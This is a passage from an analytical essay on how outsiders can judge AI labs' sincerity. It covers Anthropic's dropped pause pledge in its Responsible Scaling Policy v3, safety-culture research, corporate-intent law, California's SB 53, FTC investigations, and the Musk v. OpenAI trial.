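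The example assumes that neither lab can hire more people, but a sincere lab might respond to the shortage by hiring. It also assumes that the two kinds of work compete. If preparing for a test produces tools that help researchers find other dangers, a stronger reward could improve both.

Anthropic's experience suggests that sincere people can have this problem too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the work on the new framework, writes that the old one made the company concentrate on a few security measures, most prominently limits on how much data could leave its systems, which make a model's weights harder to steal. He worries that Anthropic therefore did too little "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks. He also warns that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording and ignore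 its purpose. Karnofsky was defending his decision to loosen the old framework, so he had a reason to emphasize its drawbacks, but his account is also unflattering to his own employer.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. The framework defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards the company would need once its models reached certain capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of the framework was its "commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the required level. The company described the procedures as ones "we are unilaterally adopting". In a later edition, it called the framework a public commitment not to train or deploy models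 capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

The pledge had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a footnote that covered a much more ordinary situation. If a competitor had reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then urge the US government to regulate.

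Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general pledge to pause.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic must have them, unless the exception applies | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt them alone |
| When Anthropic will delay a model | Whenever its safeguards fall short of the required level | When it has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them |
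| Plans for improving safety | Required safeguards, which Anthropic left largely undefined at the higher levels | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reports on risk | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | An overall assessment of risk every three to six months, including some models that only staff use |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It also promised a serious effort to match any better safeguard a competitor used, if it could do so at a similar cost. But Williams and Freund point out that the default had changed. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if its competitors were careless. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its competitors strengthen theirs or if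 it is far enough ahead.

The new framework leaves more to the discretion of Anthropic's staff. Once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. The reviewer could confirm that a risk report appeared on time even if its reasoning was poor. Karnofsky accepts that the framework does little to ensure good reports. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies whose reports are poor.

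He also acknowledges that such policies depend on people who believe in them. When asked why Anthropic hadn't designed the framework to improve a company where nobody valued safety, he replied that this had never been a good goal, because nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules detailed enough for that without also requiring things that turn out to be unhelpful. If he is right, the change makes motive more important. If tests covered only 50 percent of the 1,000 decisions in the example instead of 70, the gap between the sincere lab and the self-interested one would grow from 15 to 25 points.

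### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) added that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out before the trial ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain findings were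 unlikely to do that, especially when American politics had turned against regulation.

It also doubted it could meet the highest standards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, had concluded that no one could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky's other reason concerns honesty. Under the old framework, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models weren't that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he expects more honest reports now that a bad finding has less severe consequences. This is a good argument for having models assessed by people who wouldn't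 suffer from a pause, but a weaker one for abolishing the pause, because the threat of a pause also made the assessment important.

He had already told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that it "was never the intent" of such policies to make a company pause regardless of what others did. The model policy that he and METR promoted in 2023 suggested an escape clause for a company whose competitors were racing ahead. A company that used the clause was supposed to say openly that its work was no longer safe.

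This is good evidence of what Karnofsky and METR intended, but Anthropic wrote its own policy, and Karnofsky didn't join the company full time until January 2025. Anthropic had publicly stressed the pause and its willingness to act alone. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended such policies in an October 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky now holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

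Some readers were angry. One commenter on the forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but never that this depended on what competitors did. Another commenter said the change broke "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had relied on it.

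One commenter objected to his contrast between cautious and incautious developers, arguing that developers are cautious only if they act cautiously, and that it is reasonable to stop calling a company cautious if it speeds up to keep pace with a reckless one. Several asked why Anthropic wasn't campaigning harder for regulation. Karnofsky had agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies", but only in the middle of a long post. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic dropped the pledge because only common rules can solve the problem, it should be pressing for those rules more actively than it seems to be.

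Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive about the change as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that keeps a commitment it won't follow. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff working on the goals in its roadmap. Outsiders could have checked such a promise, and it would have limited how far the company could neglect work that brings it no reward.

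### Three verdicts on the dropped pledge

One could conclude that Anthropic was insincere from the start, that it was sincere and then changed, or only that it made a promise it did not keep. The last conclusion makes no assumption about motive, so it is compatible with either of the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, wrote that he had never believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and had been right to call it empty. On the forum version of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader wanted to give him credit but asked where he had said so in advance. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a review from before the change, contains a clearer forecast. The reviewer thought that the company had presented the policy misleadingly, that the policy didn't strictly require a pause, and that Anthropic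 probably wouldn't pause.

That forecast looks accurate now, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders were insincere. People can sincerely make a promise that others rightly expect them to break. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some companies had made commitments they may have thought they would keep, but wouldn't have kept.

The policy also changed what Anthropic did. According to Karnofsky, its security team said it couldn't meet the new requirements without more people, and got them. He believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like this policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. A policy meant only for show probably wouldn't have had these effects. But leaders might have sincerely intended to carry out the easier parts of the policy without ever seriously considering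 the harder ones.

If Anthropic was sincere in 2023, its leaders may still give safety the same weight but have concluded that pausing alone wouldn't help. Or they may have come to care more about growth and found the argument about competitors convenient. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026. His account makes a sudden reaction to commercial pressure less likely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one.

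Outsiders can learn little from the change about which explanation is right, because either kind of lab might have made it. Karnofsky argues that a company with a genuine interest in safety should drop such a pledge because the pledge distorts its work. He also expects a company that made the pledge for appearances to abandon it once it became a burden. Anthropic's conduct under the new framework may be more informative, because the explanations lead to different expectations about it.

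| Explanation | What to expect from Anthropic now |
|---|---|
| It was insincere from the start | It meets its new goals where they are cheap or visible, and drops the others |
| It was sincere, and its beliefs changed | It works on goals that bring no commercial benefit, and might still pause if it thought a pause would help |
| It was sincere, and its priorities changed | It behaves from now on much as if it had always been insincere |
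| The promise did not hold, for whatever reason | It is likely to revise its new promises too when they become expensive |

Those who judge only by conduct can point out that the pledge lasted 29 months and that Anthropic withdrew it without ever pausing under it. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions since February. An outsider can learn a good deal from those dates alone about whether a written commitment will survive for three years, even if Anthropic was right to drop the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that almost nobody wants Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it promised to, but he still thinks it has to answer for breaking a promise and for making one it was bound to break.

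A regulator doesn't need to decide which explanation is right. A lab can withdraw a voluntary pledge under any of them, so if a safeguard is important enough, the law should require it. A funder can similarly put her conditions in a contract, and she needs to judge the lab's motive only for what the contract can't cover.

The choice matters most to a recruit. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Anthropic was always insincere, a 0.3 probability that its priorities changed, and a 0.5 probability that only its beliefs changed. The probability that it is sincere now is then 0.5, and with the figures in the first example she should expect it to act carefully in 55 percent of its untested decisions. If former employees persuaded her that the company's priorities hadn't changed, and she moved that 0.3 to a change of beliefs, the figure would rise to 70 percent. She might reasonably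 decline a job at 55 percent and accept it at 70. She doesn't need to decide whether the leaders were insincere in 2023 or lost their concern for safety later, because she would be joining the same lab either way.

The difference between lying and changing one's mind matters to people who are assigning blame. A journalist can report that Anthropic dropped its pledge without knowing why. To write that the company lied, she needs evidence that its leaders didn't mean the pledge when they made it. Someone who took a job because of the pledge might forgive a change of mind more easily than a deception. A public figure who endorsed Anthropic because of the pledge should correct the endorsement in either case.

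### Attitudes and performance in other industries

All of this assumes that people's attitudes help predict how carefully their organization behaves. Nobody has established how well attitudes predict this at AI labs, but researchers have studied the question in industries where pollution and accidents are easier to measure.

For *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They interviewed managers, compared the mills' pollution records, and sorted approaches to environmental management into five styles, from "environmental laggards", who resist the rules, to "true believers", who see protecting the environment as the right thing to do.

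Gunningham and his colleagues found that three decades of tightening regulation and political pressure had greatly reduced pollution and made the mills more alike. Most mills did more than the law required in at least some respects. Management style helped explain the remaining differences, as did pressure from neighbors and environmental groups, but regulation did not. This fits the example of the tested and untested decisions, where rules improve everyone's behavior and attitudes matter in what the rules leave open. But 14 mills spread over several management styles are too few for a reliable estimate of how much attitudes matter, because one unusual mill could change the result.

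Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) had a much larger sample. They used a survey of 2,876 employees at 63 American nuclear power sites, nearly all those in the country. The survey measured safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously people take safety. Its topics included whether managers showed a commitment to safety and whether employees felt free to raise concerns. Morrow and her colleagues compared each site's results with other measures of its performance, including unplanned reactor shutdowns and government inspectors' findings.

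Sites with a better safety culture tended to perform better in the same year, but the evidence that culture predicted later performance was less clear. The relationships were also modest. A correlation of 0.3, for example, is statistically significant with 63 sites, but it means the survey accounts for only 9 percent of the variation among them. An outsider who knew a site's survey score could improve her forecast a little, but she would still often be wrong about individual sites.

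The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because good performance may produce good survey results. Employees at a site that has had a smooth year may conclude that its managers care about safety, while those at a site with several emergency shutdowns may conclude the opposite. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), in which Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined the results of many workplace studies, found that past injuries predicted employees' ratings of their organization's attention to safety better than those ratings predicted later injuries. A site with newer equipment or more money might also have both fewer problems and happier staff.

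To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to measure attitudes first, then see whether those attitudes predicted later accidents among workplaces with similar past records and equipment. This would be hard to do with AI labs because there are so few. A correlation across the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A lab could learn more by comparing its own teams over several years, but outsiders would need access to the results.

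People who want to judge labs only by their conduct can also reply that these studies didn't measure motives. An employee who says that her manager welcomes bad news is mostly reporting how the manager has behaved. Gunningham and his colleagues likewise judged management style partly by what managers did. On this view, the studies show that some patterns of conduct predict others, so an outsider can ask how a lab treats employees who raise concerns without asking what anyone there wants.

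This is largely right about the surveys, and it narrows the practical difference between the two positions. Someone who cares about motive and someone who cares only about conduct could agree to send the same questionnaire to a lab's staff, but they would still disagree about what to expect if the lab's circumstances changed. Suppose two mills have the same pollution record and the same survey results, one because its managers care about the river and the other because angry neighbors keep complaining. If the neighbors move away, the managers' motives give a reason to expect the second mill to pollute more than the first, even though the mills' past conduct gives no reason to expect a difference.

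## How law and regulators judge the intent of organizations

Fraud depends on what the accused knew and intended, so a court trying a company for fraud has to decide whose mind counts as the company's. Countries have settled this with practical rules, without agreeing on whether a group can have a mind. Lawmakers have also created offenses for which the company's intent doesn't matter.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose a lab publishes a report telling customers that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The outside experts who reached that conclusion had tested an earlier version, and the lab's own researchers later found that the final version could help.

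In one variant, the sales manager who writes the report knows about the later finding and omits it to win a large contract for the lab. Her superiors know nothing about it. In the other, a researcher knows about the finding but never sees the report, and the report's writer hasn't heard about the finding, so nobody lies. Countries define fraud differently, but we assume here that it always requires someone who knew the statement was false and meant to mislead customers for gain.

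### Whose mind counts as the company's

English courts traditionally looked for a guilty mind at the top of the company. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco store advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and put out full-price ones. The store manager didn't notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco had a defense if the offense was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken reasonable care. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the manager was another person, because only directors and senior officers who managed the company and spoke for it could count as Tesco itself.

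This rule, known as the identification doctrine, makes it easier to convict a small company than a large one. The director of a three-person firm may write its sales letters herself, but the directors of a big lab write very few of its statements. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for fraud and other economic crimes. A company is now also guilty if a senior manager commits one of these crimes while acting within her authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the company or a substantial part of it.

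American federal courts apply a much broader rule, respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The Supreme Court approved its use against companies in criminal cases in 1909. Prosecutors have to prove that an employee committed the crime as part of her job and at least partly to benefit the company, but her rank doesn't matter. A company can be convicted even if the employee disobeyed instructions. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland, against his superiors' orders, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association.

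*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further by combining what different employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that by presenting several smaller checks at once. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts, though it also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report.

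If a court pooled the two people's knowledge in the second variant, it would find that the lab knew its claim was false. It would still lack evidence that anyone meant to mislead, because both people acted innocently. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let pooled knowledge prove a guilty state of mind in a case about false claims by a government contractor.

Under Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intent by showing that its board or a senior manager authorized the offense. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offense, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture here includes attitudes, policies and usual practice across the company or in the part where the offense happened. A court may consider whether a senior manager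 had approved similar offenses before, and whether the employee who committed the offense had good reason to expect approval.

In the first variant, Australian prosecutors would want to know whether sales staff had previously received bonuses despite hiding bad results. A written policy against false statements would be a poor defense if everyone knew that managers ignored it. This approach resembles the view that a lab's sincerity lies in how it makes decisions, whatever its members privately feel. But prosecutors have rarely used the provisions on culture, so it is unclear how much evidence a court would require.

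The UK has also created offenses of failing to prevent a crime, starting with bribery in 2010. Since September 2025, a large organization has been guilty if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, unless it can prove it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager knew, but they must show that somebody committed fraud, so this offense wouldn't cover the second variant either.

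| Rule | What prosecutors must prove | The sales manager lies | Nobody knows enough to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, *Tesco v Nattrass* | Someone at the top had the guilty intent | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| UK, economic crimes since 2023 | A senior manager committed the fraud within her authority | Guilty if she runs a substantial part of the business | Not guilty |
| US, respondeat superior | Any employee committed the fraud on the job, partly for the company | Guilty | Not guilty |
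| US, pooled knowledge | Employees between them knew the facts | Unnecessary, since she knew them all | The lab knew, but proof of intent is missing |
| Australia, Part 2.5 | Leaders authorized the offense, or the company's culture allowed it | Guilty if managers tolerated such lies | Doubtful |
| UK, failure to prevent fraud | An employee or agent committed fraud to benefit the company | Guilty unless it had reasonable procedures | Not guilty |

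A fraud conviction would therefore mean different things in different countries. Under the *Tesco* rule, it would be strong evidence against the lab's leaders. An American conviction might show only that one sales manager was dishonest, so an outsider deciding whether to trust the leaders would need to read the evidence.

### Whether a compliance program is more than paper

One employee's crime can make an American company guilty, so a great deal depends on whether prosecutors choose to charge the company. The Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells them to consider the company's efforts to prevent crime, including whether its compliance program is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", and whether it works in practice.

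The guidance restates the question about good faith, which sounds like one about motive, as whether the program has the resources and authority to work. Prosecutors look at the compliance staff's experience and budget, and at whether the company has refused the staff's requests for more resources. Under the September 2024 edition, they also compare the technology a company uses to detect risks with the technology it uses to find business opportunities. To judge authority, prosecutors ask whether compliance officers can go directly to the board and who decides their pay and promotion. They also ask which deals the company stopped or changed because a compliance officer objected, and whether it disciplined senior offenders as well as junior ones.

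Outsiders could ask similar questions about safety teams. Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power would be evidence about resources. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would count in its favor as evidence of how it has responded in the past. If a head of safety had objected to ten releases and delayed none, a prosecutor would want to know what happened each time, because her objections may have been weak or she may have had no power.

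A company can pass this test without caring about obeying the law for its own sake. It may have paid for a strong program because it feared prosecution. The test measures whether the commitment is real in the sense that the program can change what the company does, and this matters most to a prosecutor deciding how much punishment or supervision the company needs. Unlike most outsiders, prosecutors can also demand the budget requests and the emails.

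### California's law on false safety claims

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, is a California law written for AI labs. It took effect in January 2026 and forbids developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law's text, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

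The ban exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A lab therefore breaks the law if it makes a false claim sincerely but carelessly, or if it makes a plausible claim that it knows is untrue.

| A materially false or misleading statement | Reasonable under the circumstances | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Made in good faith | Allowed | Forbidden |
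| Made in bad faith | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the second variant of the invented case, everyone acted in good faith, so the lab's defense would depend on whether it was reasonable to publish the report without asking the researchers about the final version, and it probably wasn't. In the first variant, the sales manager acted in bad faith, but the lab could argue that the executives who approved the report believed it. The law doesn't specify whose good faith counts, so a court might face the same problem as in *Tesco*.

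Lawmakers added the exception while the bill was going through the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against the larger developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller ones too.

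The same law treats a lab's failure to follow its safety framework differently. Larger developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and the penalty for failing to comply has no exception for good faith. They can lawfully withdraw a promise by changing the framework, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, worried that labs would avoid the ban by saying nothing about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce that danger. Larger developers also can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But a cautious lawyer might advise a chief executive not to discuss extinction in interviews, and outsiders would then lose some of the informal evidence they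 use to judge him.

### Deception without intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a company that never meant to deceive anyone. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them.

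Both variants of the invented case could meet this standard, because customers are equally misled whether the sales manager lied or nobody told her about the finding. The FTC might have more trouble proving that the claim was material. A hospital that handles dangerous viruses may care whether a model can help make weapons, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals probably doesn't consider that when choosing one. The FTC's standard is therefore better suited to claims about privacy or the safety of users than to claims about catastrophes, which SB 53 covers directly.

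Intent matters more when the agency seeks money. It can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without showing that anyone was dishonest. But to win refunds for customers after such an order, it generally has to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. To win civil penalties from a company that broke one of its rules, it has to show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that its conduct was deceptive and forbidden.

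On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

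In mid-October the FTC confirmed a report by Maria Curi of Axios that it had sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Curi's source said the FTC also plans to question top executives and later send demands to other AI companies. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

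The request for marketing materials makes sense under the deception standard, because investigators can compare what the companies told customers with what happened in the incidents. But a subpoena is only a demand for evidence. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that, as of the start of October, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation or what it might do about one. An outsider who lowered her opinion of either lab because of the subpoenas alone would be guessing at the investigation's result.

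SB 53 and the FTC's standard work best for factual claims that were wrong when a lab made them. Promises are harder to judge, since a company can break a promise it meant to keep. English judges dealt with this in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors said they were borrowing money from the public to improve its buildings and expand its trade, but they really wanted it to pay urgent debts. The court held them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as "the state of his digestion", so someone who misstates his purpose misstates a fact.

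On this reasoning, a court could decide that a lab lied about its mission, but only with evidence of what its leaders intended when they stated it. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a lot of this evidence.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million over several years. By 2017 its founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts that Musk wanted control and the others refused. He left the board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

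Musk first sued in February 2024, then withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. He said that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, "stole a charity". His main claim was that they had breached a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and requires whoever holds it to use it for that purpose. Musk also claimed that the two men and OpenAI had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted the court to send as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

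To win the main claim, Musk first had to show that a charitable trust existed. Whether one did depended on his communications with Altman and Brockman at OpenAI's founding (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He then had to show that they violated the trust by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control of the for-profit arm. Good motives would not necessarily have been a defense, because a trustee who spends a trust's money on another purpose can breach the trust even if they sincerely prefer that purpose.

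The trial lasted three weeks, and the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and notes. The most damaging item for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, was a November 2017 entry in Brockman's journal. In it, he acknowledged that the founders couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they turned it into a benefit corporation months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. Five witnesses described Altman as dishonest, and Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

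The journal entry suggests that Brockman saw a conflict between what the founders were saying and what they were considering. It doesn't show what he intended when Musk made his first donations two years earlier. The size of Brockman's stake is even weaker evidence, since hardly anyone in 2017 could have expected OpenAI to become so valuable.

OpenAI also presented evidence about intentions. Its lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company, on condition that he controlled it, and that his donations were unconditional. Altman and OpenAI denied ever promising that the organization would always remain a nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and that one pointed to the value it had created for the nonprofit. Altman testified that the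 founders had thought no one person should control human-level AI, "no matter how good their intents are", as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

None of this evidence decided the case, because the nine jurors unanimously found on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the final decision was the judge's. She accepted the jury's findings and dismissed the claims that day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for its conclusion (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

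Musk could not sue over harm that occurred before the cutoff dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three counts. Musk testified that he did not discover how far OpenAI had departed from its mission until 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI replied that the subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had been public since 2019. The jury had to consider when Musk knew enough to sue, so his state of mind, not OpenAI's, mattered to the verdict.

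Under the verdict form, jurors stopped once they found that the claims were filed too late. They never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff. The case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding mission. After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer said that the company had been faithful to its mission, and Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the court had endorsed neither claim.

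Musk announced that he would appeal, but he couldn't immediately file an ordinary appeal because other parts of the case were unfinished. On May 19 he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the court record written after August 10, found that she had not done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The xAI appeal mentioned in some news reports concerns a separate trade-secrets lawsuit.

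If the case reaches an appeals court, Musk may find it hard to overturn a finding about when he knew something. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) says the advisory verdict has "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk would have to appeal the judge's decision. In July, the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. The remaining claims are mostly about competition, and OpenAI has its own claims against Musk and xAI, so even a full trial of them might not answer the question about the mission.

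State attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts, and California's declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI. It is unclear whether a donor can bring such a case against an AI lab. A recruit who took a lower salary because she believed in the mission would probably have an even weaker claim.

### Blame, prevention and permission

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked. A fraud conviction condemns a company as dishonest, so it would be unfair to convict one for an honest mistake. Severe punishment for such mistakes might also make companies afraid to say anything useful.

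Prevention is different because its purpose is to stop the harm. A health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant closes the kitchen without asking about the owner's intent. Customers would be in danger while she investigated his motives, and he could lie about those more easily than he could hide the rats. Closing the kitchen also doesn't label him a criminal.

Some crimes don't require proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket company's president who was charged after rats contaminated food in a warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the contamination, only that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent it. The fine was $250, which may be one reason an offense that doesn't require intent seems tolerable.

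Preventive law sometimes considers character as well. Before someone can take certain senior jobs at a British bank, regulators must be satisfied that the person is "fit and proper", which includes being honest. Regulators already have detailed rules about what banks may do, but they also check character because they can't watch every decision, and a dishonest director could do great damage before they noticed.

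The usual division suits a regulator, who wants to prevent harm, and a journalist who accuses a lab of lying, which is a form of blame. The recruit's position is closer to that of a bank regulator, who has reason to consider leaders' character along with their record. She does too, because she is deciding whether to add to the lab's power, rather than punishing it or setting rules for it.

A recruit shouldn't adopt the criminal courts' standard of proof, however. If jurors thought there was a 60 percent chance that a lab's leaders had committed fraud, they would have to acquit, because convicting an innocent person is a serious injustice. A recruit who thought the same could reasonably turn down the job, because she wouldn't be punishing anyone and might work there for years before a court had proof. Someone deciding whether to join OpenAI in 2018 couldn't have read the journal entry Brockman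 wrote in 2017.
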